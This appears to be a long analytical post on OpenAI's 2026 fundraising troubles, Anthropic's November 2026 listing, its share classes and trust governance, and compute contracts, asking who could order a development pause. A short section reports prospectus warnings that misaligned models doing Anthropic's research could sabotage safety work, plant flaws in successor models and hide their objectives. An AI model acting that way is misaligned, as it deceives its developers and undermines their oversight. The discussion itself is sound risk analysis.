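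OpenAI had reason to worry about being compared with Anthropic. In the latest quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares, against roughly $567 million at Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

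OpenAI received the first $11 billion on November 6, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, from investors including SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund. The FT still put the total at about $11 billion on December 1, although CNBC reported a higher figure. By then OpenAI had cut its target to up to $20 billion and given investors more time to commit.

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) details the FT's findings. One adviser to wealthy clients said that none of them had expressed interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. OpenAI replied that its annualized revenue had grown by more than 70 percent in the third quarter. It expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its 2026 figure.

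Most of the FT's sources were negotiating the price or deciding whether to pay it, and some of them gain if OpenAI looks weak. But the cuts to both the fundraising target and the valuation are hard to explain unless demand fell short. Anthropic was only one cause, since investors had become less enthusiastic about AI companies in general and also valued Anthropic below the $2 trillion they had once expected.

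### Why the price matters more than the dilution

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners hold a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. The new investors' percentage is the amount they pay divided by the valuation after they have paid it. If OpenAI raises $20 billion at $1.4 trillion before the new money, they get 20/1,420, or 1.41 percent. At $1.25 trillion they get 20/1,270, or 1.57 percent. (If the two valuations already include the new money, the figures are 1.43 and 1.60 percent.)

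Existing owners therefore give up an extra sixth of a percentage point of the company, worth about $2 billion. That is small for a company that loses more than $13 billion in a quarter. The lower price has other, larger effects than this dilution.

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares. Shares that would have been worth $1.4 million at the higher price are worth $1.25 million at the lower one, so OpenAI has to give a new employee 12 percent more shares to provide the same value. Rivals recruit from the same small group of researchers, and Anthropic's employees now hold shares with a public market price.

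The price also affects what later investors will pay, and OpenAI expects to need them. In January it did not expect to make a profit until 2030. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion, well above The Information's figure of $665 billion, and warns that these obligations are fixed while OpenAI's revenue is not. IFR, a capital markets magazine, quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as writing that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance." If OpenAI had to raise a further $200 billion, new investors would get 12.5 percent of the company if it were valued at $1.4 trillion before the investment, and 13.8 percent if it were valued at $1.25 trillion.

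Investors who bought in March have a paper gain of 47 percent at the new price. But an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the March price made sense only if OpenAI later listed at $1.2 trillion or more (The Irish Times, *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, 2026). The latest valuation is only slightly above that, and two investors told the FT that OpenAI might have to list for less than $1.25 trillion.

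SoftBank is especially exposed to a fall in OpenAI's valuation. It expected to own about 13 percent of OpenAI after its last payment, a stake worth nearly $20 billion less at a valuation of $1.25 trillion than at $1.4 trillion. It also borrowed the $10 billion it paid in July, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times. A fall in OpenAI's valuation raises that ratio and leaves one of OpenAI's largest backers with less room to borrow for the next round.

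Banks and customers may also take the price as a sign of whether OpenAI will last. In October 2024, immediately after the $6.6 billion round, OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024) announced a $4 billion credit line and noted that many of the lenders were also OpenAI customers. OpenAI expanded the line to about $4.7 billion when it closed the March 2026 round. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) relays the FT's suggestion that OpenAI would hate to become the Lyft to Anthropic's Uber.

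A lower valuation has two opposing effects on how much a slowdown would hurt a company. Shareholders have paid for less future growth, so a slowdown would disappoint them less. But a company struggling to sell its shares would be hurt more by bad news.

### Whether fundraising speeds up releases

If OpenAI needs a good price every few months, it may be tempted to release models sooner than it otherwise would. Several launches came close to fundraising dates. When OpenAI announced the $122 billion round on March 31, it mentioned its recent launch of GPT-5.4. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month it filed confidentially. On November 5 it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, and the first $11 billion arrived the next day.

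These coincidences are weak evidence, because OpenAI releases models so often. Counting GPT-6 Astra, it launched four in about eight months. At that rate, nearly half of all days fall within two weeks of a launch. SoftBank had also agreed to the March price on February 27, and the investors who sent money on November 6 had presumably settled their terms before GPT-6 Cyber appeared.

Reuters' October story is better evidence of a motive. It reports that OpenAI hoped to use revenue growth after its latest model to support a higher valuation. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also said growth picked up after the June launch, following a slow start to the year. So OpenAI has a financial reason to release a strong model before it approaches investors. But this doesn't show that OpenAI released a model early to raise money, and none of these reports describes it cutting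 a safety test short for a funding round. An internal schedule that OpenAI moved up after setting a date with investors would be much stronger evidence.

Competition for customers could produce the same hurry. By April, OpenAI had changed its product plans twice in six months, first in response to Google and then to Anthropic, according to the FT report summarized by The Standard (2026). Some investors disliked the changes, which they thought could leave OpenAI vulnerable to both rivals. In that case, investors were not simply pushing the company to react faster.

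Raising a lot of money may also let a company wait. The Information estimated that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a headline on Faisal's site. At that rate, the full $122 billion would last more than two and a half years, though Amazon might not have paid its conditional $35 billion and OpenAI's bills are likely to grow. OpenAI halted training in the summer, a few months after the March round, and in September it still asked for a valuation at least 64 percent higher than in March. Investors refused to pay that much, but their complaints to the FT were about spending and unclear accounts rather than the halt.

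The $20 billion OpenAI is now seeking would last only about five months at the 2026 rate. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it wanted the money partly as a reserve in case its 2027 listing is postponed again. A larger reserve would make it easier for OpenAI to delay a model without running out of cash. But it began seeking more money only six months after raising $122 billion, and a company that raises money that often nearly always has an upcoming round that a delay could harm.

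## Anthropic's stock market listing and who controls the company

OpenAI raises money by negotiating with a few large investors. Anthropic instead listed on the stock market in November 2026, raising nearly as much as OpenAI's $122 billion round while giving the new shareholders almost no say in how fast it develops AI.

### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The planned range was $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The offering was initially 980 million shares worth $81.3 billion, already more than SpaceX's record. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more. The seven chip and cloud companies bought their shares in a private placement, a sale to selected investors outside the public offering.

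| Part of the sale | Shares | Value at $83 | Who received the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the original offering | 956,351,354 | $79.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares in the original offering | 23,648,646 | $1.96 billion | The seven founders |
| Extra shares for the banks | 147,000,000 | $12.20 billion | Anthropic |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.00 billion | Anthropic |
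| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.54 billion | |

Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from the listing and expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, a small part of their holdings, for about $280 million. Each still owns 239 million to 242 million shares, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026).

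The "fully diluted" valuation of $1.5 trillion, which includes shares still owed to employees and others, implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation despite a higher share price of $97, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. The lower count presumably excludes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic sold just under 8 percent of the company, while OpenAI sold 14 percent in March for a similar sum.

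### Five classes of shares

Most companies give each share one vote and an equal claim on profits. Anthropic separates voting rights from claims on profits, and in its prospectus describes the result as a "novel capital and corporate governance structure."

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
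| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three. The founders own roughly 9 percent of the fully diluted shares, but their Class F share has 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can choose those three directors without anyone else's support. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing that 50.1 percent.

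Most of the founders must agree to use this power. If they cannot, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

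The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve renewable one-year terms. Four of the five positions were filled in October. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it.

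### Who could order a long pause

Suppose some of Anthropic's leaders want to stop training more capable models for a year while its competitors continue.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, could stop a training run as part of managing the company. A year's pause would be harder to sustain without the board's support, since it would affect revenue and leave expensive compute idle. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board has the final say over management. If all seven directors voted, four could order or forbid the pause, and they could dismiss Amodei if he refused.

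The trust could not order a pause itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. But if the directors it had elected opposed a pause, the trust could replace them with people who favored one, and the new majority could then order it. This would take time, and one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement.

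The founders could replace the other three directors, but those three could not outvote the trust's four. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could impose a pause on unwilling founders only if enough employees supported it or stayed out of the dispute. A pause might make those employees' shares less valuable.

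Public shareholders could neither order the pause nor block it. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The exception would be a split among the founders, which a year's pause might cause. If the founders could not agree on whom to elect, the public's votes could determine who fills the three general seats, but the trust would still control a majority of the board.

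Business partners with Class N shares could not vote on the pause either, though some could pressure Anthropic through their supply and financing contracts.

A pause is most likely to last if the founders and the trust both want it. If only the founders want a pause, they can begin one, but the trust's directors can end it. If only the trust wants one, the outcome may depend on the employees.

### What Anthropic tells investors about risk and speed

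About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It warns that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." A catastrophe could also be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover.

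One of these risks comes from Anthropic's use of its own models to develop AI. The models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." If they were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend, they could undermine the research or introduce flaws into the next generation of models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure this problem.

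But Anthropic also depends on AI-driven research to compete. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop," and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage in which AI agents could build and train models themselves, and warns that full self-improvement might make it easier for humans to lose control. A slowdown aimed at the most dangerous work would therefore interfere with the work Anthropic thinks it most needs to do.

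Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic will not pace on its own is reasonable as a prediction, but too strong if taken as a binding refusal, because Anthropic has only declined to promise such a pause. The prediction fits the company's position in June, when it wrote that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let "the least cautious actors catch up," as Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* reports. However, Anthropic tells buyers on the first page of the prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That leaves room for a pause that competitors do not join.

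The State of AI points out that Anthropic used to risk little by talking about existential risk, and even benefited from it as marketing, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. This makes the prospectus's warnings more credible than a blog post. But liability also encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case if they sue. The long list is therefore evidence that Anthropic takes these risks seriously enough to disclose them, but weaker evidence that it would give up revenue to reduce them.

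Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This emphasis is unsurprising because a prospectus is meant to inform buyers of shares, but it makes the document a poor guide to what Anthropic thinks it owes the public.

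### What the directors may do at shareholders' expense

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already turn down profitable business if they believe this will benefit shareholders in the long run. They have less freedom to pursue a social purpose for its own sake. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified advertising site Craigslist, who had tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend such a policy unless it aimed to increase the company's value for shareholders.

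The directors of a public benefit corporation may accept lower profits to protect the public, without showing that a pause will eventually recover the lost profits. They must inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and not make a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. If the directors had evidence that a model was dangerous and considered the downsides of delay, a court would probably accept a long pause.

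But a court would probably also accept a decision not to pause. Directors who had considered the danger could conclude that a pause would only help less careful competitors, which is close to what Anthropic has argued in public. The law lets directors give up profit for safety but does not set a minimum level of safety.

Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than the value of 2 percent. At the offering price, 2 percent of Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Listing has thus made such a suit affordable for many investment funds and some charities, whether they think Anthropic is moving too fast or too slowly.

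Other members of the public cannot legally enforce this duty, even though the directors must consider their interests too. Someone injured by an AI system might still have an ordinary claim for damages.

### Disclosure and lawsuits over a slowdown

A listed company must publish regular accounts and discuss trends it expects to have a material effect on its business, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. It must also announce certain events within four business days, including canceling a major compute contract and signing an important agreement outside the normal course of business. A binding agreement with competitors to slow down would probably count as such an agreement. Stopping a training run is not itself one of the listed events.

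These rules could make coordination a little easier to check. In the repeated game, pacing fails if rivals take too long to notice cheating, and Anthropic's regular accounts would show them how much it was spending on research. But the accounts would not show exactly what it was training, and a company could speed up through better methods without spending more. Rivals that have not listed, such as OpenAI, do not have to publish the same information.

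Slowing down is not securities fraud, even if the share price collapses, because investors must generally show that the company misled them. They would have a strong case if Anthropic stopped training in December and told them in January that development was on schedule. Their case would be much weaker if the pause did not make any of the company's statements misleading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main federal rule against securities fraud. Under that rule, investors must also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

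People who bought shares in the offering can also sue if the prospectus was materially false or incomplete, and they don't have to prove that Anthropic intended to mislead them. If the shares were worth $60 when they sued, they could recover at most $23 a share, or about $26 billion for all 1.127 billion shares in the public offering. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall in price had another cause.

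A company that might slow down is therefore safest telling investors so in advance and updating the warning when the situation changes. In a 2023 case against Facebook, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. A general warning that safety concerns may delay products would give Anthropic little protection if it had already decided to delay one.

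Even a weak lawsuit costs money and takes up management time, so the prospect of one might make directors more hesitant to pause. It might also make them document their reasons more carefully, which would help them defend a pause.

### Whether listing makes restraint harder

According to AI Productivity, the listing will put Anthropic on a "quarterly earnings treadmill" that could threaten its long-term safety work. Public shareholders cannot vote the managers out, but they can sell, and a lower share price reduces the value of the shares held by people inside the company. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring. If Anthropic announced a long pause this winter, the share price would react before these employees could sell most of their shares.

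The founders would also lose money if the share price fell. Each holds about 240 million shares, so every $10 drop costs each of them $2.4 billion on paper, more than eight times what each received in the offering. They have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which reduces their personal loss. But the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price, so founders who care about the causes they plan to support still have a reason to want a high price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that the prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

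The main counterargument is founder control. Two people familiar with Anthropic's plans said the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). In an ordinary listed company, an activist investor could buy shares, campaign against a pause and try to replace the board. At Anthropic, that campaign would fail unless the founders supported it or disagreed about it, and even then it could win only three board seats.

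Founder control protects whatever the founders want to do, including racing. Mark Zuckerberg also has voting control of Meta and has used it to spend heavily on AI despite investors' complaints. At Anthropic, founder control makes restraint depend more on what the seven founders believe and less on what shareholders demand.

Anthropic's cash also makes it easier to delay a model. The proceeds of the listing, added to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted in October, give the company about $248 billion. Zinner puts the contractual payments due in the year after September 30 at $70.7 billion. The cash would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, even with no revenue from customers. A delay could endanger the funding round that OpenAI needs to complete within months, but Anthropic does not depend on such a round. Its cash will protect it less as larger payments come due, since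 its commitments total roughly $900 billion.

Founder control and cash probably matter more than stock market pressure during a pause of a few months. If a pause lasted several years, compute bills could force the founders to raise more money, and even investors who cannot vote can refuse to provide it.

The share price is little help in deciding between these views. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) puts the first trade at $111.50. The shares closed at $81.91 three trading days later, then recovered by December 1. Much of the early fall came during a general sell-off. Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) reports that on November 20 Anthropic lost 8.5 percent, Nvidia 14 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 5.3 percent. The recovery came around the time that Anthropic joined a stock index,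 which can lead funds that track the index to buy shares whatever they think of the company. The offering price is slightly more informative. Investors paid more than Anthropic had planned to ask, after it had told them that they would have almost no influence and that its directors could put the public's interests ahead of profits. They may have approved of that arrangement, or doubted that it would cost them much.

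## Chip and cloud companies as shareholders and suppliers of rival developers

Anthropic's public shareholders can do little to influence its pace except sell their shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold shares without votes, but Anthropic depends on them for computing capacity and owes them payments for years ahead. Each of the three also owns part of at least one of Anthropic's rivals.

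### Who owns and supplies whom

Anthropic has published more about its contracts than any other developer. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the investments, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments. OpenAI has no prospectus, so its figures come from announcements and its suppliers' filings. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed* (AIStockWire, 2026) adds them up.

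| Supplier | Developer | Investment | Compute sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $5.0 billion in April 2026, on top of earlier investments; up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion agreed in early 2026, $15 billion of it paid at once | About $138 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | About $10.0 billion under a March 2026 agreement; up to $20 billion more; part of the November placement | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
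| Google | xAI | Bought SpaceX shares in 2015 | None known |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent in October 2025, before later rounds diluted it | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025; part of the November 2026 placement | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion agreed in early 2026 | Chips, largely through cloud companies |
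| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025 | Chips, largely through cloud companies |
| Nvidia | xAI | Joined funding rounds in December 2024 and January 2026 | Chips |
| AMD | OpenAI | None known; OpenAI can earn AMD shares instead | Chips, under an October 2025 agreement |
| AMD | Anthropic | Part of the November 2026 placement | More than $20 billion of chips if Anthropic buys them all, from 2027 |
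| AMD | xAI | Joined a funding round in December 2024 | No figure |

Shares in xAI became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged. SpaceX supplies Anthropic, which has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's Nvidia-based computing capacity by 2029.

None of these investments gives a supplier control of a developer. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Musk controls SpaceX. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's non-voting Class N shares generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to own no more than 12 percent of Anthropic, and Google no more than 14.99 percent, though each can waive its own cap.

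Amazon stands to gain or lose more from changes in Anthropic's value than its 12 percent cap suggests. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion on September 30, including $146.2 billion in convertible notes. Dividing each part of the holding by the value per share that Amazon gave it yields about 3.5 billion shares, or roughly 19 percent of Anthropic's 18 billion fully diluted shares. Some of the notes stayed unconverted because converting them would have taken Amazon over the cap, but their value still rises and falls with Anthropic's.

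The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied earlier versions of three of these relationships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, its staff found that the cloud companies had acquired large financial stakes and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control, or to limit developers' dealings with others. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about developers' technology and business. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

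Developers have since spread their business among more suppliers, but the problem of sensitive information remains. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its suppliers may learn things about its operations that "could inform their competitive strategies." The same information might help to police a slowdown, because a cloud company can see roughly how much compute a customer uses. But Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models and would gain if a rival lost business over an accusation of cheating, so others might not trust them to judge compliance.

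### How an investment comes back as sales

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer. The developer spends it all on that company's cloud services, which cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit. It has $6 billion less cash and owns shares it bought for $10 billion, so in effect it has bought them with compute. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company has lost $6 billion overall, despite the profit it reported.

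The money can also pass through a third company. When Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Those services run on Nvidia chips, so some of Nvidia's investment can return to it through Microsoft's chip orders.

Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom that is built around Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It can cover up to $42 billion of the rent by giving Broadcom notes, in effect IOUs, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Under the contract, Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so an unpaid note would double in a little under eight years.

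AMD's agreement with OpenAI lets the developer become a shareholder in its chip supplier. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys and installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The arrangement works like a volume discount that AMD pays in stock, and it gives OpenAI a reason to keep buying AMD's chips.

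Money from the suppliers themselves covers only part of these contracts. Amazon's 2026 investment in Anthropic and the further financing it has promised total $20 billion, or 18 percent of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Google's equivalent total is $30 billion, or 25 percent of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Broadcom's notes could cover about 26 percent of the $161.2 billion in rent reported by the Chinese news site 每经网 (2026) in *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺*. The rest has to come from other investors and from customers, though those customers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

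These arrangements also make profits harder to interpret. When Anthropic's valuation rises, Amazon reports gains on the Anthropic notes it holds and Anthropic reports losses on the same notes, although no cash changes hands. Anthropic valued those notes at $130.5 billion on September 30, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did.

### How much the developers have promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $276 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports the total in the prospectus as amended on November 2, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the slightly higher total from November 10.

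| Developer | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, due even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Anthropic | $437.4 billion | Probably purchase contracts and leases already running, without leases yet to start |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | Signed compute contracts at their maximum value, without data center leases |
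| Anthropic | Roughly $800 billion | Probably the main contracts in the October prospectus, plus an estimate for later TPU capacity |
| Anthropic | $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, including leases yet to start |
| OpenAI | More than $665 billion | Chip and data center commitments by July |
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | Signed compute contracts at their maximum value |
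| OpenAI | $1.15 trillion | Infrastructure obligations, probably including announced chip purchases |

The origin of the $437.4 billion figure is unclear. The November 10 total included $451.2 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not started by September 30. Without those leases, the total is $449.7 billion, which is close enough to suggest that $437.4 billion is an earlier version of the same count.

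The figure of roughly $800 billion is Mowshowitz's, from the October prospectus, in which Anthropic had not yet filled in its own totals. 每经网 lists the contracts in that version. Cloud services from six suppliers come to $475.8 billion, Broadcom's equipment lease to $161.2 billion and AMD's chips to more than $20 billion. Anthropic also estimated that it would pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Together these make $782 billion to $807 billion. (Forlini puts rent under a five-year lease at $125.2 billion, and using that figure instead would lower the sum by $36 billion.)

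The $900.9 billion total is newer than the $800 billion one and also covers different commitments. It leaves out the later TPU capacity, because Anthropic doesn't yet know how much it will pay for it, and includes leases missing from 每经网's list. It is the best single figure for what Anthropic has signed, but too high for what it must pay whatever happens. According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total was in agreements that had unmet conditions or that a party could terminate. The remaining $681.6 billion is closer to a firm obligation.

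AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total for OpenAI's contracts consists of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $138 billion with Amazon and $42.4 billion with the smaller suppliers CoreWeave and Cerebras. PitchBook's $1.15 trillion matches a late 2025 count by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, which included about $540 billion for planned purchases from the chip companies Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD. Some of those purchases were not firm orders, so AIStockWire's total is a better measure of what OpenAI has signed. But it is unclear from the public documents whether OpenAI could cancel the contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which make up $688 billion of that total.

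Whether a developer can afford to slow down depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in all by the end of 2030. The remainder averages about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, or 1.7 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company sets its commitments so that it could still pay if growth were near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If it has kept to that policy, it could also afford a slowdown that held its growth to that level.

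### What happens when a developer cuts its orders

If Anthropic used less capacity from Google or Amazon than its contracts require, it would have to pay the difference. It can end those contracts, or its contract with Microsoft, only if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. They cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, and from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Canceling would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year but return the computing capacity to the owner of xAI, a direct competitor. A pause by one developer could therefore speed up another unless both had agreed to slow down. SpaceX can also cancel, so a rival could take away a large part of Anthropic's compute.

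Suppliers vary widely in how much they would suffer from losing a contract with Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each contract with the supplier's revenue. The contracts equal 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue, 2.1 percent of Microsoft's and 4.1 percent of Alphabet's, but 39 percent of Broadcom's and 63 percent of SpaceX's. For Nscale, a young data center company, the figure is about 23 times its revenue, and the company could hardly survive losing the contract.

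A slowdown that also included OpenAI would be more serious for the cloud companies. By spring 2026 the two developers accounted for about half of the $2 trillion of future orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion of these orders at Oracle, all from OpenAI. A supplier that has borrowed to build data centers must repay its lenders even if the developer stops paying, so one developer's cuts could put other companies in financial trouble. But where compute is scarce, a supplier can rent the capacity to someone else.

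### Whether a developer could afford a pause

Suppose a developer owes $60 billion a year for compute and earns $70 billion. Over a six-month pause, it would owe $30 billion and, if its customers stayed, earn $35 billion. That leaves a margin of $5 billion, so it could cover its contracts from revenue unless revenue fell by more than about 14 percent. With $10 billion in savings, it could cover them through a fall of about 43 percent. Both percentages ignore wages and other costs, which would lower them.

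Anthropic has no such margin, but it has far more savings. Two quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would total $33.9 billion, slightly less than the $35.4 billion it owes in an average half year. If its revenue halved, it would be about $18 billion short over that half year, before wages and other costs, which is about 7 percent of the roughly $248 billion it had after its listing. OpenAI was already losing more than $13 billion a quarter, so it would have to draw on its savings immediately.

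Anthropic owes the minimum payments in its compute contracts whether or not it trains new models, so they are not an extra cost of pausing. A pause would cost Anthropic revenue, because its models would be older than its rivals'. The contracts limit how much revenue it can lose, and for how long, before it runs out of money.

A developer can also use the spare capacity to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent much more on compute for future models than on serving customers, and it earned nearly $7 for each dollar of compute it used to serve them. If customers are waiting for capacity, moving some compute from training to serving them could offset much of the lost revenue. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to buying extra computing capacity at short notice, which is some evidence that customers are waiting.

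The extra sales would probably earn less than $7 per dollar, since Anthropic already serves many of the customers willing to pay most. In a joint pause, every developer would have spare capacity to sell at the same time, which would push prices down. But customers would have no newer model to switch to, so each developer would be less likely to lose them.

Safety research could also use the capacity. It would bring in little or no revenue, but its compute would add almost no cost, because the developer would have to pay for that compute anyway. However, if a company keeps its research clusters running during a pause, outsiders will find it harder to tell safety work from the training the company has promised to stop.

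### Which way shared investors push

As a common owner of Anthropic and OpenAI, Amazon has a reason to want less rivalry between them, but it also sells compute to both. Its minimum sales to Anthropic average $11 billion a year, and its stake in Anthropic was worth more than 20 times that in September. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's valuation would cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of those sales. Amazon's attitude to a slowdown should therefore depend mainly on how the slowdown would affect the developers' valuations. Those might rise if both companies saved money on training, or fall if investors expected less growth.

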